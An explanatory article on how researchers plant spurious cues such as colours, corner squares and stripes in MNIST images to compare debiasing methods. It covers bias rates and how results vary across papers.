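# Planting artificial shortcuts in MNIST to compare debiasing methods

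## What a planted shortcut is and why researchers use one

A planted shortcut is a false cue that an experimenter adds to a dataset's images so that it usually predicts the label. Experimenters often use MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. They might put nearly all the 3s on a blue background and nearly all the 7s on a yellow one, train a neural network on the coloured images, and check whether it still recognises a 3 on yellow. Researchers use such datasets to compare debiasing methods, which are training methods meant to make a model rely on the digit rather than the cue.

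MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28 × 28 greyscale picture of one digit from 0 to 9. Random guessing scores about 10%, and the task is easy by modern standards. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained a small network with two hidden layers that classified 96% of the test digits correctly. They then added a grey square to a corner of each image. Its shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The same network design, trained on the altered images, scored 55% on the test set. The digits had not changed, so the drop was not due to the handwriting.

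### Shortcuts in ordinary training

Standard training adjusts a network's parameters to make the average error on the training images as small as possible. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or "vanilla" training. The objective doesn't distinguish features that define a class from features that merely tend to accompany it. A network that relies on an accompanying feature has learned a shortcut.

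Waterbirds is a widely used photographic example. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear in front of water. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) explains that each image combines a bird from one photo collection with a background from another. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). A classifier that looked only at the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%) right, but it would get all 56 waterbirds on land wrong.

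A network can learn to rely on background or colour even when the real feature is also present. To explain why, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, pictured a plane with digit shape along one axis and colour along the other. If each digit has its own colour in training, many boundaries across that plane separate the training classes perfectly. Some of them use colour alone, and the training images give no reason to prefer one that uses shape. Kim and colleagues expected networks to use colour because it is simpler to extract.

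### Signal, bias and label

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) formally defined the problem in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*. For an image X with label Y, the signal S is whatever is essential for recognising X as Y, such as the shape and skin pattern of a frog. The bias B is a cue that is not essential but correlates with Y in the data, such as the swamp behind the frog. Changing B, for example by moving the frog to a desert, should not change Y.

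In training, B and Y are dependent, so B helps to predict Y. At test that dependence changes, while each value of B stays as common as before:

$$p(B^{tr}, Y^{tr}) \neq p(B^{te}, Y^{te}), \qquad p(B^{tr}) = p(B^{te})$$

Here *tr* stands for training and *te* for test. Bahng and colleagues call this setting cross-bias generalisation. For example, a model might train on frogs in swamps and birds in the sky, then be tested on frogs against the sky and birds in swamps. They require B to keep its overall frequencies to exclude a different problem, in which the test images contain new surroundings, such as indoor scenes when the training photographs came from the wilderness. If the joint distribution of S, B and Y stays the same, the evaluation is in-distribution, which is what most benchmarks measure.

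For coloured digits, S is the shape of the digit, B is the colour and Y is the number from 0 to 9. The bias rate, which papers write as ρ or p_bias, is the share of training images whose cue is the one assigned to their label. At a bias rate of 0.99, a classifier that reads only the colour is right about 99% of the time in training, but only about 10% of the time on test digits with random colours. Bahng and colleagues built such a classifier using filters one pixel wide, which detect colour but not shape. It scored 10.0% on randomly coloured digits at every bias rate they tried.

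The definition depends on a judgement about what is essential, which can be hard to make for photographs. Li and Vasconcelos (2019) point out in *REPAIR* that relying on a particular kind of feature is not bad in itself. If recognising a type of scene depends on spotting certain objects, a good scene classifier should use them. Colour in MNIST is clearly not essential, since the original images were grey and people could read them.

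Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, call an image bias-aligned if it shows the usual pairing of cue and label, like a bird in the sky, and bias-conflicting if it does not, like a bird on the ground. On planted data, a bias-conflicting image is one whose cue belongs to a different label. These images are deliberately scarce, with about 600 in the full MNIST training set at a bias rate of 0.99, or roughly 60 per digit. They are the only training images on which a colour-only rule fails.

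### Reasons for planting a cue

Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by shuffling a dataset and holding back part of it for testing. If the dataset contains a shortcut, the held-back part contains it too, so a model that depends on the shortcut gets a high score. Li and Vasconcelos showed this with a planted shortcut. They coloured each digit with a shade drawn from a distribution specific to its class, trained a small convolutional network on the coloured images, and tested it on both coloured digits and the original grey ones. With the most informative colours, accuracy on grey digits fell close to the 10% expected from random guessing, while accuracy on coloured digits stayed high. The coloured test set alone would have suggested that the network had learned to recognise digits. Li and Vasconcelos add that more images of the same kind would not help, because the problem is how the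 data were produced.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, attribute part of the problem to shuffling. The handwriting in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the dataset's makers mixed it so that the training and test sets had similar writers. Mixing makes the two sets more alike, but it also removes the evidence of which patterns hold across groups of writers. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, still warn that a shortcut can stay hidden when the validation set has the same correlation as the training set.

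The obvious remedy is a test set without the correlation, but one is hard to build from photographs because somebody has to find or make unusual pictures, such as frogs in the sky. Bahng and colleagues could not get an unbiased version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they sorted its images into clusters by texture and averaged accuracy over the combinations of texture and class. For video, they trained on ordinary clips and tested on a small set in which mime artists perform the actions without the usual surroundings. Even for cats and dogs, Kim and colleagues had to sort the training photographs by hand into bright and dark animals. The test labels were not public, so they trained a separate network on all 25,000 training photographs and used its predictions as the correct labels.

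A planted cue mostly removes these problems. The experimenter knows which cue each image carries, so nobody has to add bias labels (annotations of the cue) by hand. Bahng and colleagues could therefore report accuracy separately for all 100 combinations of digit and colour, with the same number of test images in each, and see exactly where a model failed. They could also raise the bias rate from 0.99 to 0.999 without changing anything else. The experimenter can also remove the cue. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on grey versions of their images and got 73.0% on their test set, which is roughly the best score to expect from a method that ignores colour completely. The figure is low because they had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Researchers seldom have a reference score like this for real photographs.

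Training on MNIST also takes little computing, so researchers can repeat each experiment many times. This matters because results can vary between training runs, and a comparison based on one run may be luck. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) used only 200 training images per digit and averaged over 100 trials. For photographs, they cut ImageNet down to six groups of animals, partly because training on the whole collection takes so much computing, and averaged over ten runs by default. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) averaged most of their digit results over three runs but had the computing for only one run per model on celebrity faces and on questions about images.

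Researchers plant shortcuts so that they can tell whether a debiasing method worked. Coloured digits don't resemble photographs, however, and how far the results transfer is a separate question.

### From Decoy MNIST to the present

In 2017, Ross and colleagues added grey squares to the corners of MNIST images and called the result Decoy MNIST. They were studying explanations and wanted to show that penalising a network for attending to the wrong pixels could change what it learned. A year later, Kim and colleagues presented planting as a contribution in itself, proposing "bias planting protocols" for public datasets with coloured digits as the first case. Li and Vasconcelos published their own coloured digits in 2019, as did Arjovsky and colleagues, who reduced the task to two classes and split the training data into batches with different bias rates. In 2020, Bahng and colleagues moved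 the colour to the background, and Clark and colleagues tried three different cues to check that their method did not depend on one of them. By 2021 there were enough methods to need a comparison, and Shrestha and colleagues tested seven on a harder dataset with seven cues around each digit.

Researchers still use the test routinely. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) evaluated a new debiasing method on Bahng and colleagues' digits with coloured backgrounds, at bias rates of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.997, as well as on face photographs and online comments. Vitry and colleagues treat coloured digits as one of three standard benchmarks for spurious correlations, together with Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes an experiment that uses a watermark instead of colour.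 The watermark appears on every training image of the digit 6 and on 20% of test images, whatever their digit.

Some dataset names mean different things in different papers. Shrestha and colleagues complained in 2021 that "Colored MNIST" was a two-class task in some papers and a ten-class task in others. The abbreviation CMNIST is still used inconsistently in 2026. It means two classes with red and green digits in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, five classes in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, and ten classes with a colour for each digit in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. "Biased MNIST" also has two meanings. Adding an author's name in brackets distinguishes the versions, as in Colored MNIST (Arjovsky) or Biased MNIST (Shrestha).

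The table lists the main versions. In an unbiased test set, the cue is random with respect to the label. In a reversed test set, it usually points to the wrong label.

| Name | Source | Classes | Planted cue | Bias rate in training | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | Ross and colleagues | 10 | Shade of a grey corner square | 1 | Unbiased |
| Colored MNIST | Kim and colleagues | 10 | Digit colour | 1, with adjustable spread around each colour | Unbiased |
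| Colored MNIST | Li and Vasconcelos | 10 | Digit colour | 1, with adjustable spread around each colour | In-distribution; also grey MNIST |
| Colored MNIST | Arjovsky and colleagues | 2 (digits 0–4 and 5–9) | Red or green digit | 0.8 and 0.9, in separate batches | Reversed |
| Biased MNIST | Bahng and colleagues | 10 | Background colour | 0.99 to 0.999 | In-distribution and unbiased |
| Synthetic MNIST | Clark and colleagues | 10 (4 for the stripes) | Background colour, corner patch or coloured stripes | 0.9 | In-distribution and unbiased |
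| Colored MNIST | Lee and colleagues | 10 | Digit colour | 0.95 to 0.995 | Unbiased |
| Biased MNIST | Shrestha and colleagues | 10 | Seven cues, including colours, position and texture | 0.7 for each cue | Unbiased |
| CMNIST | *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* | 5 | Colour | 0.995 | Unbiased |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, even where the dataset name is the same. On Colored MNIST (Arjovsky), a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that read every digit perfectly would score 75%, and 70% is close to the ceiling. Colored MNIST (Lee) has no such noise, so a model that scores 70% gets nearly a third of the digits wrong. A model that read only colour would score about 10% on both. On Lee's version, which has ten classes, that is the same as guessing. Arjovsky's version has two classes, so guessing would give 50%, and a model that scores 10% has followed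 the colour to the wrong answer nine times out of ten.

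## How the false cue is written into the image

To plant a cue, an experimenter needs a digit image, its label and a function that changes pixels. The procedure that Bahng and colleagues used for coloured backgrounds is typical:

1. Choose ten colours and assign one to each digit. Call the colour for digit *y* b(*y*).
2. For each training image, pick b(*y*) with probability ρ, the bias rate. Otherwise pick one of the other nine colours.
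3. Paint the chosen colour into the image and leave the label alone.

If the nine other colours are equally likely, an image of digit *y* gets colour *b* with probability

$$P(B = b \mid Y = y) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } b = b(y) \\ (1-\rho)/9 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At ρ = 0.1, every colour has a probability of 0.1 for every digit, so the colour carries no information about the label. Bahng and colleagues used this setting for their unbiased test set. The same painting function therefore produces the training and test images, and only the draw in step 2 changes.

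The experimenter can also save the drawn value alongside each image. Clark and colleagues did so and trained a model on the saved values alone. Because that model can rely only on the cue, it is useful in some debiasing methods.

The datasets differ most in step 3. The experimenter can color the background or the digit, or add a small square or a pattern, and the choice affects how easily a network learns the cue.

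### Colour behind the digit or on it

Lee and colleagues also chose ten distinct colours, but applied them to the digit's strokes instead of the background. A person would find both kinds of image about equally easy to read, but their pixel values are arranged quite differently.

Let *v* be the original grey value of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let **c** be the chosen colour as a triple of red, green and blue values. A simple way to write the two operations is

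$$\text{digit colour: } \mathbf{x} = v\,\mathbf{c} \qquad\qquad \text{background colour: } \mathbf{x} = v\,(1,1,1) + (1-v)\,\mathbf{c}$$

The colouring function in the PyTorch Concepts library (*Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.mnist*) carries out the first operation for two colours. It creates an empty image with three colour channels and copies the grey digit into either the red or the green channel.

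A red 3 made this way has some non-zero values in the red channel and zeros everywhere else. The positions of those values give the shape, and their channel gives the colour. Outside the strokes *v* is 0, so the pixels are black whatever the colour. The cue and the signal are therefore in the same pixels, and erasing the coloured pixels also erases the digit.

This overlap also affects what a network learns about shape. A fully connected network has a separate weight for each pixel in each channel. If nearly all the 3s in training are red, the green-channel weights rarely get input from a 3, so what the network learns about the shape of red 3s does not automatically apply to green ones.

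Converting the images to greyscale doesn't fully remove the cue. The usual conversion multiplies red by about 0.30 and green by about 0.59, so a fully bright red stroke becomes a darker grey than a fully bright green one, and the colour cue turns into a brightness cue. Rescaling each image so that its brightest pixel equals 1 would fix this, but the experimenter can choose this fix only because they know how the colour was added.

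When the background is coloured, the colour fills the pixels outside the digit's strokes. The edge of the coloured area still traces the digit, but masking those pixels removes the colour and keeps the handwriting.

Colouring the strokes also makes the amount of colour depend on the handwriting, so a thin 1 has much less of it than a thick 8. In *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022) designed a dataset with one colour on the left of each image and another on the right. They put both colours on the background, because a slanted 1 can lie almost entirely on one side and leave only a tiny area of stroke for the other colour.

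Li and colleagues also tested whether the placement of a single colour changes the results. They trained a fully connected network on digits with coloured strokes and on digits with coloured backgrounds, at four bias rates, with three runs of each. They used standard training and several debiasing methods. One of these methods, PGI, estimates which training images carry the usual cue and which do not, then trains the classifier to make similar predictions for the two groups. The table gives percentage accuracy on bias-conflicting test images.

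| Bias rate | Standard training, digit colour | Standard training, background colour | PGI, digit colour | PGI, background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71.0 | 55.1 | 70.6 | 33.9 |
| 0.98 | 39.2 | 21.8 | 57.5 | 18.1 |
| 0.99 | 18.7 | 5.4 | 41.9 | 12.9 |
| 0.995 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 27.0 | 10.0 |

Standard training did worse with a coloured background than with coloured strokes at every bias rate, by 6 to 17 points. This is probably because the background covers far more pixels than the strokes, so a fully connected network receives the colour through many more of its inputs. PGI lost much more, between 17 and 39 points. With coloured backgrounds at bias rates of 0.95 and 0.98, it did worse than no debiasing.

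Li and colleagues suspect that PGI is too sensitive to its hyperparameters, such as the weight on the term that pulls the two groups' predictions together, but they did not test this by retuning it. PGI's results were also unstable, with a standard deviation of almost 16 points over three runs at a bias rate of 0.95 with coloured backgrounds. Their own method, DebiAN, lost at most 4 points at any bias rate when the placement changed.

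The placement of the colour can reverse the ranking of two methods. At a bias rate of 0.995, PGI beat DebiAN when the strokes were coloured (27.0% against 24.8%) but lost to it when the background was coloured (10.0% against 20.9%).

### Squares and single pixels

A cue can also be much smaller than the digit. In Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues put a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. On the usual scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, the shade *s* in the training images depended on the digit *y*:

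$$s = 255 - 25y$$

In the training images, the square's shade is 255 minus 25 times the digit, so a 0 gets a white square (255), a 3 gets 180, a 7 gets 80, and a 9 gets a dark square (30). In the test images, the shade is random.

The square covers 16 of the 784 pixels, or about 2% of the image. It seldom touches the handwriting, since MNIST digits sit near the centre. Any one of its pixels is enough to identify the digit, which equals (255 − *s*)/25. But the network has to find the right corner and distinguish shades that differ by only a tenth of the full range. Grey values also occur along the soft edges of pen strokes, so a grey pixel is only informative in a corner.

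Ross and colleagues used a network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. Its test accuracy fell from 96% on plain MNIST to 55% on Decoy MNIST, but its training accuracy rose from 98% to 99.6%. Judged by training accuracy alone, the squares would have seemed to improve the network.

A network that read only the square would have scored about 10% on the test images, so this one must have used the handwriting as well. Suppose, as a crude model, that it followed the square on a share *q* of the test images and was right on 10% of those, and that it read the handwriting on the rest and was right on 96%. Then

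$$0.10\,q + 0.96\,(1-q) = 0.55$$

which gives *q* ≈ 0.48. A real network blends the two kinds of evidence within a single image, so this is only a rough guide to how much the square mattered.

Ross and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes, including a 7 that the network classified as a 3. They used two explanation methods, input gradients and LIME. Input gradients measure how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. LIME makes many altered copies of the image, records the network's answers and fits a simple model to them. With both, they traced the error to the square in the corner. This error would be expected if the 7's square happened to have a shade near 180, which went with 3s in training. They also based their training penalty on input gradients.

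The 55% figure is specific to one small network. In *Correcting Classification*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2021) trained a Bayesian convolutional network on Decoy MNIST. A Bayesian network learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Theirs scored 72.5% before they tried to correct it. They changed both the architecture and the training method, so the 17-point difference can't be attributed to either alone.

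Another small cue uses position instead of shade. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) added white pixels, the same shade as the strokes, to the background of MNIST images, in positions that depended on the digit. They were testing ISNets, a family of networks that learn to ignore the background.

For comparison they trained a standard ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network, and tested it in three ways:

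| Test images | Accuracy of the standard network |
|---|---|
| White pixels in the same positions as in training | 100% |
| No white pixels added | 65.4% |
| White pixels in misleading positions | 12.4% |

The same architecture scored 98.5% when Bassi and colleagues trained it without the cue. The second and third results are far apart because the biased network had learned enough about shape to identify nearly two thirds of the digits without the cue, but usually followed the white pixel when there was one. Removing the cue therefore tests whether the network can use the digit's shape, while a misleading cue tests whether it follows the shape or the pixel when they conflict.

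Experimenters can cleanly remove a cue made of white pixels or a corner square, since what remains is an ordinary MNIST image. Removing a background colour is harder to interpret because it leaves the background black, which the network may never have seen behind a digit in training. A drop in accuracy could then come from the unfamiliar background as well as from the missing cue.

A cue can also be more visually complex. In a second experiment, Bassi and colleagues used photographs of 120 dog breeds and wrote a number identifying the breed in the background of each. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A standard ResNet50 learned to read the numbers but learned almost nothing about the dogs, scoring 1 with the right numbers, 0.547 without them and 0.454 with misleading ones.

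### Grids and stripes

Clark and colleagues' three datasets differ mainly in how the images are coloured. In each dataset, an image gets the modification matched to its label 90% of the time and a different, randomly chosen one otherwise. Background uses the familiar scheme of one colour for each of the ten digits. Patch and Split hide the cue among colours unrelated to the label.

Patch divides the background into a 5 × 5 grid. The upper-left cell, which takes up about 4% of the image, has the colour that matches the label, and the other 24 cells have random colours.

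Because of the random cells, a network needs the colour's position to identify the cue reliably. Suppose the random cells use the same ten colours as the informative cell. Each colour then fills an average of 2.4 of the 24 random cells, and the colour that matches the label also fills the informative cell, which raises its average to 3.4. A network that only measured how much of each colour the image contained would therefore have a weak and noisy signal. Bahng and colleagues' colour-only network is roughly of this kind, as it averages the results of its one-pixel filters over the whole image. It can easily detect the colour of a plain background, but it would do poorly on Patch. A network that responds specifically to the upper left corner can get the cue from one pixel.

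For Split, Clark and colleagues divided the image into vertical stripes. The centre stripe has a random colour, and the colours to its left and right together form the cue, an idea they credit to Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019). Each image gets a random pair from the set assigned to its class. To keep the number of pairs manageable, they used only the digits 1 to 8 and grouped them into four classes.

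Encoding the label in two places makes it possible to choose pairs so that neither colour is informative by itself. Clark and colleagues do not list their pairs, but an invented example with four colours and four classes, A to D, shows how this can work:

| | Right stripe red | Right stripe blue | Right stripe green | Right stripe yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left stripe red** | A | B | C | D |
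| **Left stripe blue** | B | C | D | A |
| **Left stripe green** | C | D | A | B |
| **Left stripe yellow** | D | A | B | C |

Each class has four pairs. Class A, for instance, has red with red, blue with yellow, green with green, and yellow with blue. If the left stripe is red, the image could belong to any of the four classes with equal probability, and the same goes for every other colour on either side. Both colours together settle the matter. Writing L and R for the left and right colours, and considering only images whose cue matches the label,

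$$P(Y = A \mid L = \text{red}) = \tfrac{1}{4} \qquad\qquad P(Y = A \mid L = \text{red},\, R = \text{red}) = 1$$

No single colour or region in such a dataset predicts the label, although the cue as a whole predicts it perfectly. Using two stripes doesn't guarantee this, because with a less balanced set of colour pairs, each stripe alone would give some information about the label. With ten classes, the same scheme would need ten colours and 100 pairs, which probably explains why Clark and colleagues reduced the task to four classes.

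### How the cues compare

| Cue | Source | Size | Position | In the same pixels as the digit? | Random distractors | Pixels needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | Bahng and colleagues | Most of the image | Everywhere behind the digit | No | None | One |
| Digit colour | Lee and colleagues | Varies with the handwriting | On the strokes | Yes | None | One bright stroke pixel |
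| Corner square | Ross and colleagues | 16 pixels | One of four corners, at random | Rarely | None | One, in the right corner |
| White pixels | Bassi and colleagues | Small | Depends on the digit | No | None | One, if its position is known |
| Patch | Clark and colleagues | About 4% of the image | Upper left cell | No | 24 random cells | One, in the right cell |
| Split | Clark and colleagues | The side stripes | Both sides of the centre | No | Random centre stripe | Two, one on each side |

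The evidence is mixed on whether large cues do more harm than small ones. Most of these datasets can't be compared on this point because they were tested with different networks and bias rates. Clark and colleagues, however, used the same network and bias rate for their three cues. When they made the cue random, the accuracy of standard training fell by 28 points on Background, 32 on Patch and 6 on Split. Shrinking the cue from the whole background to one cell in 25 therefore did not reduce the harm.

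The patchwork in Patch hides the cue, but Clark and colleagues point out a confounding factor, which is that it may also distract the network from the digit. Their figures are consistent with this, since accuracy on Patch was also about 5 points lower than on Background when the cue still matched the label as often as in training.

The small drop on Split suggests that a network is less likely to adopt a cue if it has to combine two places to read it, though the comparison is not entirely fair because Split has four classes and the others have ten. Ross and colleagues also give a counterexample, in which a network learned a cue that needs more than one pixel. They used a toy dataset of 5 × 5 colour images with two classes. Two rules separated the classes perfectly: whether all four corner pixels had the same colour, and whether three neighbouring pixels in the top row all had different colours.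 No single pixel is enough for either rule. The network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training, even though it involves pixels at opposite ends of the image.

Whether the cue overlaps the digit matters most for which methods experimenters can use against it. Bekkemoen and Langseth observe that if people knew the irrelevant features before training, they could remove them by preprocessing the data. Blacking out the four corners of Decoy MNIST images, for example, would make the dataset very close to plain MNIST. ISNets need a mask for each training image that separates the foreground from the background, and they learn to ignore the background. This works for white pixels, squares, grids and coloured backgrounds, but it can't work for coloured strokes, because a mask that keeps the digit also keeps its colour.

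## How strongly the cue is tied to the label

After choosing a cue, the experimenter decides how often it should match the label. Small changes in this setting can greatly affect what a network learns. In one series of experiments, a network with standard training read most digits correctly at a bias rate of 0.99 but learned almost nothing except colour at 0.999. Papers describe the setting on several scales, which makes their results easy to misread.

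### Converting between the scales

Bahng and colleagues report the bias rate, ρ. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) report the percentage of bias-conflicting images, 100(1 − ρ), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, so their 0.5% is the same setting as a ρ of 0.995 in Bahng and colleagues' paper. Both scales are still in use in 2026. De Moura Matos and colleagues report ρ, while *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* gives conflicting shares from 20% down to 1%.

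Shrestha and colleagues call the same quantity p_bias and apply it separately to each of their seven cues. At their setting of 0.7, each cue conflicts with the label in 30% of images. If the experimenter draws the cues independently, all seven conflict in only 0.3⁷ of images, or about 0.02%.

With *k* classes and *k* cues, the neutral rate is 1/*k*. For ten classes this is 0.1, where all ten colours are equally likely for every digit. For two classes it is 0.5, so a rate of 0.1 would be a strong bias towards the wrong class. Rates below the neutral value also make the cue informative. At ρ = 0 with ten classes, for example, a background in the colour assigned to 3 would show that the digit is not a 3.

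An unbiased test set still contains some bias-aligned images. In the one Lee and colleagues used, 1,037 of the 10,000 images have the matching colour by chance.

The wording of the random draw also matters. Bahng and colleagues and Clark and colleagues exclude the matching cue from it, but an experimenter could instead draw from all the colours. Suppose an image gets its own digit's colour with probability *q* and otherwise gets any of the *k* colours at random. Some of the random draws will match, so the true bias rate is

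$$\rho = q + \frac{1-q}{k}$$

With ten classes, *q* = 0.99 gives ρ = 0.991, which leaves about 540 conflicting images out of 60,000, compared with 600 at ρ = 0.99. The neutral setting, ρ = 0.1, corresponds to *q* = 0. The gap between *q* and ρ is larger with two classes, where *q* = 0.8 gives ρ = 0.9 and half as many conflicting images as ρ = 0.8.

### Colour variance

Kim and colleagues varied the strength of the cue by changing the variance of each digit's colour. They gave each digit a mean colour, then drew the colour of each training image from a normal distribution around that mean. They trained networks at seven variances, from σ² = 0.02 to 0.05. A smaller variance makes colour a better guide to the digit, so 0.02 gives the strongest bias. For each test image, they picked one of the ten mean colours at random and added random variation with the same variance as in training.

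There is no general formula for turning σ² into ρ, because the effect of the scatter depends on how far apart the mean colours are. Kim and colleagues used teal for the 1s, with red, green and blue values of (0, 128, 128), and a similar blue for the 3s, (0, 149, 182). If these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance *d* between the two colours is about 0.23. If each channel varies independently with variance σ², the share of 1s whose colour is closer to the mean for 3s is

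$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This comes to about 21% at σ² = 0.02 and 31% at σ² = 0.05. The 0s were reddish, so they would hardly ever be mistaken for 1s by colour. Scatter thus produces many ambiguous images for some pairs of digits and almost none for others, whereas Bahng's procedure can spread the conflicting images evenly over all pairs.

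Kim and colleagues' results fit this calculation. They recoloured all the test digits with the colour of a single class, and the standard network made similar mistakes with the colours for 1 and 3.

### How many conflicting images remain

A bias rate of 0.999 leaves a tenth as many conflicting images as a rate of 0.99. The table gives the expected numbers of these images in a training set of 60,000, and the accuracy that standard training achieves on Bahng and colleagues' unbiased test set. The accuracies are averages over three runs, with standard errors.

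| Bias rate ρ | Conflicting images | Per digit | Per conflicting digit–colour pair | Unbiased accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 60 (0.1%) | 6 | 0.7 | 10.4 ± 0.5 |
| 0.997 | 180 (0.3%) | 18 | 2 | 33.4 ± 12.1 |
| 0.995 | 300 (0.5%) | 30 | 3.3 | 72.1 ± 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 600 (1%) | 60 | 6.7 | 89.1 ± 0.1 |

Ten digits and ten colours make 90 conflicting pairs, such as a 3 in the colour for 7. At a rate of 0.999, the training set has fewer conflicting images than conflicting pairs, and about half of the pairs would not appear in it.

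The network got 100% on images with matching colours at every rate. These images are a tenth of the unbiased test set, so they add 10 points to each score. The network's accuracy on the conflicting images alone was therefore about 0.4%, 26%, 69% and 88%, going down the table.

Most of the improvement, 62 points of accuracy, came between 60 and 300 conflicting images, a difference of only 0.4% of the training set. The large standard error at 0.997 suggests that results there depend heavily on chance. With three runs, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 points, so some runs must have learned far more about shape than others.

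The change in accuracy has little to do with how informative colour is. Kim and colleagues define bias by the mutual information between the cue and the label, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For ten equally common digits and Bahng's colouring procedure, it is

$$I(B;Y) = \log_2 10 + \rho\log_2\rho + (1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1-\rho}{9}$$

The mutual information between colour and label is 3.21 bits at ρ = 0.99 and 3.31 bits at ρ = 0.999, out of a maximum of 3.32. Colour is almost equally informative at both rates, but ten times as many images have a colour that doesn't match their label at ρ = 0.99.

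A network that uses only colour fails only on the images whose colour doesn't match their label. If colour matches the label in 99.9% of training images, learning to read the digits can improve training accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The network may also be able to memorise the 60 exceptions, which would bring the same gain without teaching it much about shape.

### The same rate in different experiments

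The bias rate alone doesn't determine how hard a dataset is. At a rate of 0.995, standard training scored 72.1% in Bahng and colleagues' experiment but 34.6% in Lee and colleagues' experiment on Colored MNIST (Lee). Clark and colleagues used a much lower rate, 0.9, but their network scored only 67.8% on images with random background colours.

| | Bahng and colleagues | Lee and colleagues (2022) | Clark and colleagues |
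|---|---|---|---|
| Bias rate | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.9 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 45,000 | 2,000 |
| Conflicting images | About 300 | 230 | About 200 |
| Planted cue | Background colour | Digit colour | Background colour |
| Network | Four convolutional layers | Three-layer fully connected network | One convolutional layer, then a fully connected layer |
| Unbiased accuracy | 72.1% | 34.6% | 67.8% |
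| Accuracy on conflicting images | About 69% | 27.0% | About 64% |

The gap between Bahng's result and Lee's appears at more than one rate. With 1% conflicting images, Bahng's network scored 89.1% and Lee's scored 49.9%. Lee and colleagues' network reached 66.8% with 2% conflicting images and 81.6% with 5%, so it needed several times as many as Bahng's to reach the same accuracy.

The placement of the colour probably doesn't explain this. When Li and colleagues compared the two placements on a fully connected network, standard training did worse with coloured backgrounds. If the same holds for convolutional networks, Bahng's images should have been the harder ones.

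The network is a more likely cause. A convolutional network, unlike a fully connected one, applies the same filters across the whole image, which helps it recognise a shape from few examples. Lee and colleagues ran their nine methods, including standard training, on a network with four convolutional layers. But they reported only a statistic for how much the methods differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the change of network helped standard training.

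The amount of data may also have contributed. Lee and colleagues had 70 fewer conflicting images than Bahng and colleagues, and in Bahng's experiments accuracy rose steeply between 180 and 300 conflicting images. Lee and colleagues also trained for 200 passes through the data, compared with 80 for Bahng and colleagues, and chose the learning rate and stopping point using a score that gives weight to conflicting images.

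Even two experiments with the same type of network and the same placement can give different results. On conflicting test images with coloured strokes, Li and colleagues' fully connected network scored 7.9% at a rate of 0.995, while Lee and colleagues' scored 27.0%. The gap was 25 points at 0.99 and 8 points at 0.95. Other details, such as the choice of colours, the size of the layers and the tuning, must also matter.

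Clark and colleagues' result shows that the number of conflicting images doesn't by itself determine the difficulty either. Their training set had about 200, close to the 180 that Bahng and colleagues had at a rate of 0.997. Standard training scored 33.4% in Bahng's case, and Clark's network scored twice as high. One possible reason is that a tenth of Clark's training images contradicted the colour, compared with one in 333 of Bahng's. But Clark's network also had only 200 images per digit to learn handwriting from, which would have lowered its score even without a cue. The network, the training set and the rate all differed, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

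Only the effect of the cue can be partly isolated, because Clark and colleagues compared their three cues. Unbiased accuracy ranged from 58.5% on Patch to 88.8% on Split.

A bias rate is useful for comparing results within one experiment, where everything else stays fixed. To judge a debiasing method's score at a bias rate of 0.995, a reader also needs the score of standard training with the same network, images and tuning.

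### The optimiser

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how much a network relies on the cue. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, using a two-class version of coloured MNIST. The network had to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and the background colour, red or green, matched the label in 99% of training images. They trained a four-layer fully connected network with several optimisers and averaged the results over five runs.

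Muon is a recent optimiser that has become popular for training large models, partly because it is fast. All the optimisers reached nearly perfect accuracy on test images with the usual background. On images with the opposite background, Muon did better than comparable methods that process the gradient differently, especially early in training.

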